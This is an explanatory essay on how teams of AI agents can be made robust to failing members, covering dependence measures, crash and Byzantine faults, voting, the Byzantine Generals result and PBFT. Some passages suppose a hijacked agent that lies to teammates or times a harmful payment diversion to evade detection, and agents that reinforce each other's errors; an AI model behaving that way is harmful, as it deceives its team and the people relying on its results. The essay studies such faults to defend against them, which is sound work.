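# The price of dependence: what teams of AI agents give up so that no single member can make them fail

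## What it means for a team to depend on a member, and how the cost of protection is counted

An AI agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts towards a goal. Developers increasingly assign a shared task to a team of several agents, called its members. The members divide the work and rely on one another, so one that stops, makes a mistake or falls under an attacker's control can ruin the result for the whole team. Designers know many ways to make a team less fragile, but nearly all of them require extra machines and messages or make the team's work worse when nothing goes wrong. Engineers first had to weigh this trade-off in aircraft computers and distributed databases, and they now face it again with robots and language models.

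An engineer might train two warehouse robots to carry long shelves together by trial and error, giving both the same reward each time a shelf arrives. This is an example of multi-agent reinforcement learning. After enough attempts, one robot may settle into choosing the route while the other follows the pull on the load. The pair is fast because only one robot has to find the way, but it is helpless if that robot's controller freezes, since the follower never learned to navigate. This weakness was not designed. It arose because the leader never failed in training, so a follower that could also navigate would have earned no extra reward.

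With language models the dependence is easier to anticipate, because people usually assign the roles. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) describe a company in which one agent processes new hires, others set up their computer access and others add them to the payroll. If the first agent enters the wrong job grade, the new employee gets the wrong salary and access to files they should not see, even though the later agents do their own jobs perfectly. Reid and colleagues call this a cascading reliability failure. More broadly, they warn organisations that control every agent involved that "a collection of safe agents does not imply a safe collection of agents".

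### Why dividing the work raises output and dependence together

Some teams are now very large. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases and found an unfamiliar enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the search took 949 agent sessions over 21.5 hours and used 215.6 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. One agent planned and ran each task, a second reviewed it, and agents opened new tasks. They started from 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins and ended with 19 reports for people to read.

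There is a clear case for dividing the search among many agents. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues), Anthropic's own paper on the search, points out that conventional software sorts sequences by features fixed in advance. Such software misses oddities that fall outside those features. A human expert might notice them but cannot read databases that double in size every four years. Hundreds of agents can cover the volume and still look at individual stretches of DNA. How far the agents did this unaided is disputed. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes only high-level direction from the company's scientists, but CNN's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports doubts on this point as part of a wider controversy.

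A team can depend heavily on a member that is identical to all the others, because of the part of the work it is doing. In that search, losing a random session would have removed about a thousandth of the work on average. But the discovery came from a side path, where one agent, reading raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme, wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". Losing that session might have lost the whole find. Yoon and colleagues trace the observation to signals inside the underlying model that respond to repeated DNA. The other agents ran on the same model, so what set this one apart was the stretch of DNA it was reading.

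Reid and colleagues also describe companies splitting customer service among separate agents for sorting requests, technical troubleshooting and escalation. To illustrate the trade with invented numbers, suppose every case needs all three stages. Three generalist agents, each handling whole cases alone, finish 10 cases an hour apiece, or 30 together. Three specialists finish 45 because each has only its own instructions and tools to keep track of. If one agent stops, the two remaining generalists still finish 20 cases an hour, but the specialists finish none because every case gets stuck at the missing stage.

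A team's ordinary performance is its result when every member works as intended. Here it is 30 cases an hour for the generalists and 45 for the specialists. Performance under failure is the team's result when a stated number of members fail in a stated way. With one member failing, it is 20 for the generalists and 0 for the specialists. Dependence is the drop from ordinary performance to performance under failure. Specialising added 15 cases an hour and raised dependence on a single member from 10 to 45.

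A long chain of agents can also fail when its members keep working but make mistakes. If ten agents each do their step correctly 98% of the time, their errors are independent, and no agent catches another's mistakes, the final output is right only about 82% of the time (0.98^10).

### Crash faults and Byzantine faults

The phrase "fails in a stated way" matters because a team can withstand one kind of failure but not another. Distributed computing has two standard kinds, at opposite ends of the range of possible failures.

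A crash fault is a failure in which a member stops working, like the frozen robot or a language-model agent whose server goes down. The member stops contributing but doesn't send the team anything false. If the other members can tell that it has stopped, they can reassign its work.

A Byzantine fault is a failure in which a member may do anything, including telling different members different things. The name comes from an allegory published in 1982 by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport and two colleagues, in which generals surrounding a city must agree whether to attack or retreat. If there are nine generals, four may favour attacking and four retreating, while the ninth is a traitor. He tells the first four that he will attack and the other four that he will retreat. The first four then attack alone, which is worse than everyone attacking or everyone retreating. In a team of software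 agents, a hijacked planner could do the same by giving the programmer one specification and the tester another.

A damaged circuit can cause a Byzantine fault without any malice, by sending different signals to different listeners. Most mistakes by language models are milder. The agent keeps working and gives everyone the same plausible wrong answer. This is still a Byzantine fault, because the definition covers any behaviour. A team built only for crash faults has no defence against it, because the faulty member never stops responding.

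Designers write *f* for the number of faulty members that a team should survive. They have to settle both *f* and the kind of fault before they can say what protection will require. Outvoting a member that gives false answers takes more members than replacing one that stops responding.

### What protection costs

The price of protection is everything a team gives up, in resources or in results, to depend less on any one member. The most visible part is redundancy, which means having more members, messages or information paths than the task needs when nothing fails. A standby agent uses memory and computing power even if it is never needed. The reviewing agents in Anthropic's search were also redundant in this sense. When the first agent had done its task properly, the review used tokens and changed nothing.

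Members that check one another also have to communicate. If every member of a team of *n* reports to every other, one round of reports takes *n*(*n* − 1) messages, which is 6 for a team of three and 90 for a team of ten. This also adds delay, since each round may have to wait for its slowest member. Language models also have to process the text of each message they receive.

Protection can also lower ordinary performance. If the engineer retrains the warehouse robots so that either can find the way, they may pull the shelf in slightly different directions. A follower that has learned to rely less on its leader may also pause at corners where it used to keep moving. The pair would then deliver fewer shelves even when both robots are working properly.

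Protection can also leave tasks unfinished. A company might release the payroll only if two agents, working separately, arrive at the same total. When the totals differ, the team abstains, meaning it gives no answer. In distributed computing, safety means never producing a wrong result, and liveness means eventually producing some result. A team that never released the payroll would satisfy safety but not liveness. Stricter checks tend to make a team abstain more often, and somebody has to handle the cases it leaves unfinished.

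The hardest loss to see is that of a contribution only one member could make. If Anthropic had required two out of three agents to notice an anomaly independently before any of them filed a report, the rule would have screened out many false alarms, and perhaps the repeating DNA too. A reviewer that looks at the evidence afterwards is less likely to reject a lone discovery, because it can confirm something it would never have spotted. But Reid and colleagues include conformity bias in their list of failure modes, where agents reinforce each other's errors when they should be judging independently. A reviewer that readily goes along with surprising reports gives less protection against wrong ones.

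### When protection pays

Some of these costs can go into a simple calculation. Suppose an unprotected team scores 95 out of 100 when every member works and 40 when one fails, while a protected version scores 91 and 85. (These numbers are invented too.) Protection lowers ordinary performance by *a* = 95 − 91 = 4 points and raises performance under failure by *b* = 85 − 40 = 45 points.

Let *p* be the chance that the failure happens during a given task. With probability *p* the protected team gains *b*, and with probability 1 − *p* it loses *a*. On average it comes out ahead when

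*pb* > (1 − *p*)*a*, which rearranges to *p* > *a*/(*a* + *b*).

Here the threshold is 4/49, or about 8%. If a failure occurs in 5% of tasks, the unprotected team averages 92.25 and the protected team 90.7, so protection lowers the average by 1.55. If a failure occurs in 20% of tasks, the averages are 84 and 89.8, so protection raises the average by 5.8.

The denominator, *a* + *b*, is the amount of dependence that protection removes. The unprotected team's dependence is 95 − 40 = 55 points and the protected team's is 91 − 85 = 6, a reduction of 49. So the threshold is the ordinary performance given up for each point of dependence removed. This also explains why low dependence is a poor goal by itself. A team that scored 40 whether or not a member failed would have no dependence, but it would give up 55 points of ordinary performance and gain nothing under failure, so its threshold would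 be 100%.

With generalists in place of its three specialists, by contrast, the customer service team would handle 15 fewer cases an hour when every agent is working and 20 more when one is down. Generalists therefore handle more cases overall only if an agent is down more than 15/35 of the time, or about 43%. Below that threshold, the company should keep its specialists and either accept the stoppages or look for a kind of protection that reduces output less.

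The chance *p* covers a failure by any member of the team, and it is easy to underestimate. If each member of a team of nine fails in 1% of tasks, independently of the others, at least one member fails in about 8.6% of tasks. This exceeds the 8% threshold, provided that the four scores stay the same at that team size and that double failures are rare enough to ignore. Independence is a strong assumption for agents that run on the same model.

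Money or time spent on protection can be included in the rule if the designer can express it in points. Call that amount *c*, and suppose the team spends it on every task. The threshold becomes (*a* + *c*)/(*a* + *b*), so extra computing worth 3 points would raise it from 8% to 14%. Higher stakes can lower the threshold. A wrong payroll, for example, may do far more harm than a slightly slow one. If each point saved under failure is worth ten ordinary points, *b* becomes 450 and the threshold falls from 8% to below 1%. Because the formula is so simple, most of the disagreement in a real case will be about which values to put into it.

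### When the failing member is hostile

A failure rate is meaningful for a worn motor because its breakdowns aren't timed to do the most harm, but a hostile member chooses when to fail. A hijacked payroll agent could handle a thousand payments honestly and then divert the next one because it is the largest. Its measured failure rate would be about 0.1%, far below any threshold in the examples so far, but useless for estimating the damage. Averaging over the ways a member might misbehave fails for the same reason, since an attacker will pick the most harmful one available.

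Comparing worst cases is sounder. For each design, the designer finds the lowest score a hostile member could force, then prefers the design whose lowest score is highest. Researchers have also used this idea to train teams. The table adds a third design and a column for a hostile member to the invented example.

| Design | Every member works | One member stops | One member does its worst |
|---|---|---|---|
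| No protection | 95 | 40 | 15 |
| A spare takes over when a member goes silent | 91 | 85 | 15 |
| Members check each other's work | 86 | 82 | 78 |

Scores in the last column, for a hostile member, can never exceed those in the column before it, for a member that stops, because a hostile member may also stop. The spare protects well against crashes but does nothing against a member that lies and deliberately keeps responding. Mutual checking looks like the worst design in normal operation but is by far the best under attack.

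Worst-case comparison ignores how likely an attack is. A team that adopts mutual checking loses 9 points on every ordinary task to guard against an attack that may never happen. The designer also has to fix *f* and specify what a hostile member can reach, because if every member could be hostile and do anything, all designs would score zero and the comparison could not separate them.

A compromise is to estimate the chance that an attacker gains control of a member, and to assume the worst about what happens next. Mutual checking then has *a* = 9 and *b* = 78 − 15 = 63, and it is worth using if the chance of a hijack on a given task is above 12.5%. The threshold is much lower if a successful attack would be very damaging. The weak point of this method is the estimate, because attackers prefer easy targets. Leaving a team unprotected can therefore raise the chance of an attack, and months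 without one may mean only that nobody has yet found the team worth attacking.

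## Measuring how much the team depends on each member

A designer with a working team can replace invented scores with measured ones. In the simplest method, the removal test, the designer runs the team on a set of tasks, disables one member, runs the same tasks again and records the drop in the score. The designer then repeats this for every other member. The largest drop is the team's dependence when any one member may crash.

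*PublicAgent* (2025) tests how much a team of language-model agents depends on each specialist. The team answers questions from public datasets. One agent clarifies the question, one finds the data, one analyses it and one writes the report, while an orchestrator coordinates them. The researchers removed each of the four specialists in turn and left the orchestrator to fill the gap. Judges then compared reports from the full and reduced teams without knowing which was which. Across five underlying models, teams without the analysis agent lost 76–100% of the comparisons, and teams without the data-finding agent lost 79.5–98%. Removing either agent reliably lowered quality, but these figures don't show by how much, because a report loses whether it is slightly worse or useless.

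Testing every combination of members would give a fuller picture, but a team of ten has 1,024 possible sub-teams. The removal test needs only eleven set-ups, the full team and the ten teams with one member missing. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents that Matter*, compared the two approaches on teams doing planning, office work, web research and programming. Removing one agent at a time identified the bottleneck members about as well as methods that try many combinations, which cost 2.2 to 11.9 times as much. They also asked a language model to predict what would happen without a given agent. On planning tasks in Minecraft, its predictions were wrong in 30–52% of cases, mostly because it expected success where the reduced team failed. More capable models were not consistently more accurate, so the designer has to run the reduced team to find out.

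### What the removal test leaves out

The result depends on how the designer disables a member. When Lu and colleagues removed agents from teams with an orchestrator, most of the losses came from removing a few members, above all the orchestrator. When they instead kept every role and replaced the model behind one agent with a different model, the effects were much more even across members. The orchestrator's importance therefore seems to come more from its position than from the particular model filling it.

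*Efficiently Quantifying Individual Agent Importance in Cooperative MARL* (Mahjoub, de Kock and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for teams trained by reinforcement learning. At each step, the method copies the simulated world, makes one agent do nothing in the copy, and compares the team's reward there with the reward it actually earned. Averaged over many steps, the difference closely tracks the Shapley value, a standard measure from game theory that averages a member's contribution over all possible sub-teams. But each comparison lasts only one step, so it captures only the reward lost immediately. If the leading warehouse robot froze halfway down an aisle, when no delivery was due, the recorded loss would be zero. To measure a lasting crash, the designer has to keep the robot disabled until the end of the run. The robot should also stay where it stopped, since it can block the aisle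 for the others.

Removing a language-model agent also changes what later agents read. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) treats this as a source of bias when the aim is to credit each agent for its own work. A measure of dependence, though, should include this disruption, because a real crash would disrupt the later agents too. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) points out that some pipelines stop when an intermediate agent disappears. The measured loss is then total, even if that agent's own work contributed little.

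Members that cover for each other cause the opposite problem. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers a team in which every agent has an identical clone. Removing any one agent doesn't affect the result, because its clone still does the work, so every member scores zero. Those scores are correct if the team only has to survive one crash (*f* = 1), but they don't mean that the team can lose both copies. For *f* = 2, the designer has to remove members in pairs, and the number of tests grows quickly as *f* increases. A team of ten has 45 pairs and 120 groups of three.

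The removal test also imitates only a crash, not a member that stays active and misleads the others. *Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning* (2024) comes closer to this case by replacing an agent's actions with random ones. It trains a separate system to find the agents and moments where random actions change the team's reward least. The important agents are the ones whose actions this system leaves unchanged. Random actions approximate a malfunction reasonably well, but an attacker would choose more damaging ones, so the measured loss is only a minimum for the damage a hostile member could do.

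### Two robots and two valleys

A team can also fail when all its members work perfectly but lose contact with one another. In *Planning Not to Talk*, Karabag, Neary and Topcu (2022) studied this with two simulated robots that cross a 5 × 5 grid to reach separate targets. Mountains leave only two narrow valleys. The lower valley is shorter for both robots, while the upper runs beside a lake, and the mission fails if either robot falls in. The robots must also keep a minimum distance apart, so if both use the lower valley they have to take turns. At each step a robot moves one cell or waits, and 5% of the time it slips into a different neighbouring cell. Without messages, neither robot can be sure where the other is.

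While the radio works, the robots share their positions at every step and agree on a pair of moves. They draw the pair from a joint policy, a rule that gives the probability of each pair of moves for each pair of positions. When the radio fails, each robot continues with a simulated teammate:

1. It starts from the teammate's last reported position and the last pair of moves they agreed on, and simulates where the teammate went, including possible slips.
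2. It draws a new pair of moves from the joint policy, using its own real position and the teammate's simulated one.
3. It carries out its own half of the pair, simulates the teammate's half, and repeats from step 2.

If the radio comes back, the robot replaces the simulated position with the real one. Karabag and colleagues call this imaginary play. It can go wrong because each robot runs its own simulation, so one may simulate a teammate waiting outside the valley when the real teammate is already inside.

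### Total correlation

How much damage this does depends on how closely each robot's path follows the other's. Karabag and colleagues measure that with total correlation, which builds on entropy. The entropy of a random quantity *X* is a measure of how uncertain it is:

*H*(*X*) = −Σ *p* log *p*,

where the sum runs over the possible values of *X* and *p* is the probability of each. With natural logarithms, a certain outcome has entropy 0 and a fair coin toss has entropy 0.69. Now let *X*ᵢ be the whole path of member *i*, meaning its sequence of positions and actions, and let *X* be the paths of all members taken together. Total correlation is

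*C* = Σ *H*(*X*ᵢ) − *H*(*X*).

Suppose each robot tosses its own coin to choose a valley, and we measure only that choice. The separate entropies add up to 1.39, the joint entropy is also 1.39, and *C* is 0. If the robots instead use the radio to share a single coin toss and always take different valleys, each choice is still uncertain by itself, but knowing one reveals the other. The joint entropy is then only 0.69, so *C* is 0.69. If one robot always takes the upper valley and the other always takes the lower, nothing is uncertain and *C* is 0 again, and the robots still avoid each other without needing the radio.

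Karabag and colleagues prove that, under imaginary play,

success without communication ≥ success with communication − √(1 − e^(−*C*)).

The proof uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. *C* equals the divergence between the distribution of paths the robots take with the radio and the distribution when it never works. By a known inequality, the probability of any event, including mission success, differs between the two cases by at most √(1 − e^(−*C*)). The bound also holds when the radio works part of the time, even if contact depends on where the robots are, as it would with a mountain between them.

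The guarantee weakens quickly as *C* grows. Success can fall by at most 0.14 when *C* = 0.02, by 0.31 when *C* = 0.1 and by 0.80 when *C* = 1. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.01 would require a *C* of about 0.0001. The real loss can be much smaller than the bound, because the inequality covers every possible event, including those unrelated to success. In the shared-coin example, *C* = 0.69 allows a loss of up to 0.71, but robots that toss separate coins pick the same valley only half the time, so the loss would be 0.5 even if sharing a valley always ended the mission. The bound is lower when communication fails only occasionally. If it fails independently at each step with probability *q*, then *qC* replaces *C*, and with *C* = 1 and *q* = 0.1 the largest possible loss falls from 0.80 to 0.31.

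### What lower dependence cost the robots

To find a policy that relies less on the radio, Karabag and colleagues maximise

*v* − *δℓ* − *βC*,

where *v* is the probability of success with communication and *ℓ* is the expected number of steps. They set the penalty on steps, *δ*, to 0.01 and the penalty on dependence, *β*, to 0.4. At that setting, the planner will give up as much as 0.04 of success probability to reduce *C* by 0.1. (Some training methods put a similar penalty on the information that passes between members.) The exact *C* is hard to compute, so they penalise an upper bound on it instead, and their procedure finds a good policy without guaranteeing the best one.

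They call the result a minimum-dependency policy and compare it with a baseline that maximises success assuming the radio always works. The baseline sends both robots through the lower valley, while the minimum-dependency policy sends one through each. The last column of the table follows from the rule that the task is complete only when both robots arrive.

| Policy | Radio works | Radio never works | One robot stops on the way |
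|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0 |
| Minimum-dependency | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0 |

Without the radio, the baseline's success rate fell by 17 points, which the paper's abstract rounds to twenty percent, while the minimum-dependency policy's success rate did not measurably fall. The abstract puts that policy's total correlation at one fifth of the baseline's, but the results section puts it three orders of magnitude lower than the baseline's. This discrepancy doesn't affect the success rates.

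Protection here lowered ordinary performance by 2 points and raised performance by 15 points when the radio failed. By the rule *p* > *a*/(*a* + *b*), it is worthwhile if the radio fails for the whole mission in more than 2/17 of missions, or about 12%. Brief dropouts are a weaker reason for adding protection, because when communication failed at random steps, the baseline's success fell substantially only once more than about 40% of steps were affected.

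The gap was wider in a second task, in which three robots had to swap corners without colliding. With no communication, the baseline succeeded 17% of the time and the minimum-dependency policy 70%. The minimum-dependency policy sent all three robots counter-clockwise around the edge, which made their positions roughly predictable to one another. However, the planning problem grows quickly as robots are added. With two robots it already had 15,625 variables, one for each combination of positions and moves, and a third robot on the same grid would multiply that by 125.

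A low total correlation limits what the team loses when members can't communicate, but the zeros in the table show that it doesn't limit what the team loses when a member stops working. A designer worried about both still needs the removal test.

### Counting help, and measuring how tasks link agents

Another approach is to count how often one member uses another's work. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, did this for pairs playing Overcooked, a video game about cooking, including pairs of one person and one AI agent. In the paper, an interdependence occurs when one player's action creates a condition that the other's later action needs, such as when one player puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up. This interdependence is constructive if the onion ends up in a finished soup and the players haven't merely passed it back and forth.

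A good score is poor evidence of cooperation when the task doesn't require it. In a kitchen where either player could make soup alone, two agents trained by different methods each played with a copy of itself. Both pairs scored 120, but one averaged 10.23 constructive interdependences and the other only 1.82. When agents played with human partners, the score and the number of constructive interdependences rose together in a kitchen where neither player could finish alone (a correlation of 0.81), but hardly at all where cooperation was optional (0.19).

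The count also doesn't reliably predict how much a member's failure would hurt the team. In the optional kitchen, a player can fetch onions if their partner stops handing them over, so the pair with 10.23 interdependences might only slow down. In the other kitchen, losing either player would stop production, even with the same number of hand-offs.

*Approximate Global Convergence of Independent Learning in Multi-Agent Systems* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives a more basic measure of how far the task itself lets agents affect one another. It compares the task with separable versions, in which each agent's next state depends only on its own current state and action. The dependence level is the largest error that the closest separable version makes, in any situation, in the probability of any outcome. A level of 0 means that no agent can affect another's state. Agents that each learn from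 their own observations can still approach the best joint behaviour, to within an error proportional to this level.

In an example from Jin and colleagues, three agents each have a state of 0 or 1 and choose an action of 0 or 1. Agents 1 and 2 always share the same state, which stays the same if they choose the same action and changes if they don't. Agent 3 is linked more loosely to agent 2. From state 0, it always moves to 1 if the two choose different actions, and otherwise has an even chance of either state. The designer may let two of the agents share information and act as one. Jin and colleagues report a dependence level of 0.5 for grouping agents 1 and 2, 0.75 for agents 2 and 3, and 0.875 for agents 1 and 3.

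These figures come from replacing each broken link with a coin toss, which is not always the closest separable version. If agent 3 instead had a fixed 75% chance of moving from 0 to 1, the error would never exceed 0.25. Under the paper's definition, the level for grouping agents 1 and 2 is therefore 0.25, and a similar correction lowers the 0.875 to 0.75. Grouping agents 1 and 2 is the best choice either way, but it lowers the measure only because the link between them no longer counts, and a breakdown in agent 1 would still affect agent 2 as much as before.

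### Dependence the task requires and dependence the team learned

A designer who finds strong dependence needs to know whether the task makes it unavoidable. The warehouse follower's reliance on its leader came only from training. But if the shelf is too heavy for one robot, no training will let either of them move it alone.

*Certifying cooperation* (Molinghen, Charels and Lenaerts, 2026) gives a method for proving whether a layout requires cooperation in a grid game with coloured lasers. Each agent has to reach an exit. A laser kills any agent that enters its beam, except one of the same colour, which blocks the beam and lets others pass behind it. For each layout, a logic solver searches for a set of routes that gets every agent out within the step limit without any agent relying on another to block a beam. If the layout is solvable but no such routes exist, it requires cooperation.

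They then trained teams with five reinforcement learning algorithms on layouts with two agents and one laser. After training on 500 layouts, the teams attempted 500 new ones. Both agents got out in 70.2% of attempts on layouts that could be solved without help, but in only 0.1% of attempts on layouts that required it. In 58.5% of attempts on the layouts that required help, one agent got out and the other stayed behind, usually alive but without ever crossing the beam. When help was optional, successful teams almost never used it. Across all training-set sizes, one agent shielded another in only 161 of 178,353 successful attempts (0.09%).

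This result differs from the two-valley example, where the baseline relied on coordination it could have done without. Taking turns in the lower valley raised the chance of success by two points, so a planner that ignored radio failures chose it. Blocking a laser, however, gave an agent no direct reward, so the algorithms were less likely to discover it.

The certificates also help to interpret counts like those of Biswas and colleagues. As Molinghen and colleagues point out, a low count may mean either that the team didn't need to cooperate or that it failed to. If we know in advance whether the layout requires cooperation, we can tell which. However, a certificate holds only up to its step limit, which was 25 steps in the two-agent experiment. With more steps, the agents might find a longer route that needs no help.

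Designers of language-model teams can rarely get such a proof, because nobody can list every way of doing an open-ended job. But they can look for another arrangement that does the job acceptably without depending on the member in question. Finding one proves that the task never required the dependence, as the separate valleys did for the radio. A failed search is much weaker evidence, because there may be a better arrangement that nobody has tried.

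## How many members it takes to survive failures, including dishonest ones

When a team can't do without a job, the designer can give that job to several members. How many depends on *f*, the number of faulty members the team should survive, on whether a faulty member can lie, and on how much the others can find out about it. To survive one failure, a team may need two, three or four members for the job. A team of specialists needs that many in each specialty it wants to protect.

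A team needs at least *f* + 1 members to survive *f* failures, so that one working member remains. This is enough when faulty members only stop working and the others can tell that they have stopped. For example, a company might run one payroll agent that sends a record of every payment to a spare. If the first agent stops, the spare continues from the last record. But if the spare takes over only because it has received nothing for a minute, the first agent may still be running, and both may pay the same employee.

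### Voting

A spare doesn't protect against a member that gives wrong answers. If two agents disagree, at least one is wrong, but nobody can tell which. With three agents, a voter can compare the outputs and take the majority, which engineers call triple redundancy. Outvoting *f* wrong answers takes *f* + 1 correct ones, so the team needs 2*f* + 1 members. If each member is wrong in 1% of tasks, independently of the others, at least two out of three are wrong in about 0.03%. The voter must be reliable too, so it should be either a very simple program or the person who uses the result.

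Voting works only if all the correct members produce the same output. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) point out in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* that the members must therefore start from the same input, which is hard to guarantee. A faulty timesheet system might report 36 hours to one payroll agent, 38 to another and 40 to a third. The agents then calculate three different wages and none has a majority, although no agent made a mistake. Even connecting every processor to the same wire doesn't solve the problem, because a faulty device can send a borderline signal that some processors read as 0 and others as 1.

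The members therefore have to tell one another what they received and settle on one value. This makes their inputs equal but not necessarily correct. If the timesheet system wrongly reports 400 hours to everyone, the members will agree on 400. To catch the error, they need other sources for the hours.

### Three generals and one traitor

Members that compare what they received can also lie about it. Lamport and his colleagues describe the problem as a commander sending an order to several lieutenants, when any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. They want a method that ensures all loyal lieutenants obey the same order and, if the commander is loyal, that they obey the order he sent. In the payroll example, the timesheet system is the commander and the agents are the lieutenants.

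With three generals and one traitor, no method works. Consider two situations from the point of view of Lieutenant 1:

- The commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack. Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat. Lieutenant 1 has to attack, because the commander is loyal.
- The commander is the traitor. He orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat, and Lieutenant 2 truthfully reports his order. Lieutenant 1 has received the same messages as before, so he has to attack again.

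In the second situation, Lieutenant 2 has an order to retreat and a report that the other lieutenant was told to attack. By the same reasoning, he has to obey the commander and retreat. The two loyal lieutenants do different things, which breaks the first condition. More rounds of questions don't help if the traitor keeps his story consistent. Lamport and colleagues warn readers to be "very suspicious of such nonrigorous reasoning", because they had seen equally plausible proofs of false results. They had already published a formal proof of this result, however.

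The result extends to larger teams. If six generals could survive two traitors, three generals could use the same method, with each playing the part of two of the six. A single traitor among the three would control only two of the six parts, so the three could survive one traitor. Since that is impossible, six generals can't survive two traitors. The same argument rules out any team of 3*f* or fewer with *f* traitors, apart from the trivial case of two generals, so the minimum is 3*f* + 1. Requiring only approximate agreement doesn't lower the minimum. Three generals can't survive a traitor even if they only have to attack within ten minutes of one another.

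Four generals can tolerate one traitor among them. The commander sends his order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant tells the other two what he received, and each then follows the majority of the three orders he has. If one lieutenant lies, the two loyal ones still each have two true copies of the order. If the commander is the traitor and sends three different orders, the lieutenants are all loyal, so they end up with the same three orders. With no majority, they follow the agreed default and retreat.

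This takes nine messages. To survive more traitors, the lieutenants also have to report what others reported to them, with another round of reports for each additional traitor. The method needs 156 messages for seven generals and 3,609 for ten. It also requires that every message arrives, that receivers know who sent it, and that they can tell when a message is missing.

### Counting overlaps

On the internet, a missing message may only be late. A team of *n* members that must keep working when *f* of them are silent can't wait for more than *n* − *f* replies, because the rest may never come. Two decisions may therefore rest on different groups of *n* − *f* members. The sizes of the two groups add up to 2(*n* − *f*), but the team has only *n* members, so at least *n* − 2*f* of them belong to both groups.

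If members can crash but never lie, one shared member is enough to carry the earlier decision over to the later one. That requires *n* − 2*f* ≥ 1, or at least 2*f* + 1 members. *From Viewstamped Replication to Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Liskov, 2010) gives essentially this reasoning for a method that Liskov and Brian Oki developed in the 1980s to keep copies of a service running through crashes. The members that didn't reply may be healthy, and some of those that did may crash right afterwards. With 2*f* + 1 members, each decision is known to at least *f* + 1, so at least one member that knows it survives *f* crashes.

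If members can lie, up to *f* of the members that two groups share may deny the earlier decision. The groups must therefore share at least *f* + 1 members, so that at least one shared member is honest. That requires *n* − 2*f* ≥ *f* + 1, so the team needs at least 3*f* + 1 members. At that minimum, each group contains 2*f* + 1. For *f* = 1, the team has four members and each group has three. Members A, B and C might approve one payment as number 57 in the ledger. Any other group of three includes at least two of them. If B is hijacked and tries to help approve a different payment as number 57, A and C refuse, so the second payment gets at most two of the three approvals it needs.

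So 3*f* + 1 is the minimum for two separate reasons. In the story of the generals, every message arrives, but nobody can prove who said what. In the overlap argument, members can't tell a slow member from a faulty one, even if every message carries proof of its sender.

### Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance

Most early methods for surviving Byzantine faults were too slow for real services or relied on messages arriving on time. Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, presented one that avoids both problems, now known as PBFT. It runs 3*f* + 1 copies of a service and keeps them identical by making them carry out the same requests in the same order. One copy, the primary, proposes the order, and the others are backups. With four copies of a payroll ledger, a payment goes through five steps:

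1. **Request.** The client, here the payroll department's software, sends a signed request to the primary.
2. **Pre-prepare.** The primary gives the request the next number, say 57, and sends the proposal to the three backups. A backup refuses it if the signature is wrong or if it has already accepted a different request as number 57.
3. **Prepare.** Each backup that accepts the proposal tells all the other copies. A copy that has the proposal and 2*f* matching messages from backups (two here) knows that 2*f* + 1 copies support this request as number 57. By the overlap argument, no other request can get that much support for the same number while this primary is in charge.
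4. **Commit.** Each copy with this evidence tells all the others that it has it. A copy that collects 2*f* + 1 such messages, counting its own, makes the payment once it has carried out all the lower-numbered requests.
5. **Reply.** Every copy sends its result to the client, which accepts a result when *f* + 1 copies agree on it. At least one of them must be honest.

The commit step protects the payment if the primary has to be replaced. Without it, one copy might make the payment while no other honest copy knew that number 57 was settled, and a new primary could give the number to another request. After it, at least *f* + 1 honest copies have evidence that the number was settled, so any group of 2*f* + 1 copies that installs a new primary includes at least one of them.

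A backup starts the process of replacing the primary when its timer runs out before a request goes through. It stops cooperating with the current primary and sends the other copies its evidence about earlier requests. The next copy in a fixed rotation takes over once it has such messages from 2*f* + 1 copies, counting its own, and proposes the unfinished requests again under their old numbers. Because of the rotation, at most *f* faulty copies can be primary in a row before an honest one takes over. A single faulty backup can't force a change, because it takes *f* + 1 complaints to make the honest copies join in.

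The copies also have to be deterministic, meaning that the same request always produces the same result. Even a file's modification time would differ slightly between copies, because each reads its own clock, so in PBFT the primary proposes a time for all of them to use. Language-model agents are harder to keep identical, because two of them can word the same correct answer differently.

### Why the delay was small and the number of machines was not

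Castro and Liskov used PBFT to build a file system replicated on four machines, enough to survive one faulty copy. It took 64.5 seconds to complete a benchmark that imitates software development, 26% longer than the 51.1 seconds the same file system took without replication. A commercial file system took 62.5 seconds, only 3% less than the replicated one.

The 3% figure appears in the paper's abstract, but the 26% is a better measure of how much protection slowed the system. The commercial system was slower than the unreplicated one partly because it often had to write changes to disk before confirming them. PBFT could confirm a change once enough machines had it in memory, so the 3% figure reflects the time saved on disk writes as well as the time added by replication.

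PBFT took 3.35 milliseconds to handle a request that did nothing, 309% longer than the 0.82 milliseconds an unprotected server took. Just over half of the extra time went on communication and the rest on computation. The increase was much smaller in the benchmark because the client spent much of its time computing between requests, when replication added no delay. PBFT added 18–20% to the stages where the client was computing about 70% of the time, and 57% and 82% to the two stages where it was computing about 40% of the time.

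The four machines also work at the same time, so carrying out each request four times takes little longer than doing it once. Fast cryptography helped too. On a PC of the period, an ordinary digital signature took 43 milliseconds, more than ten times as long as an entire empty request. Castro and Liskov used signatures only for replacing the primary. For everything else, they used secret codes shared between pairs of machines, and these codes took about 0.01 milliseconds.

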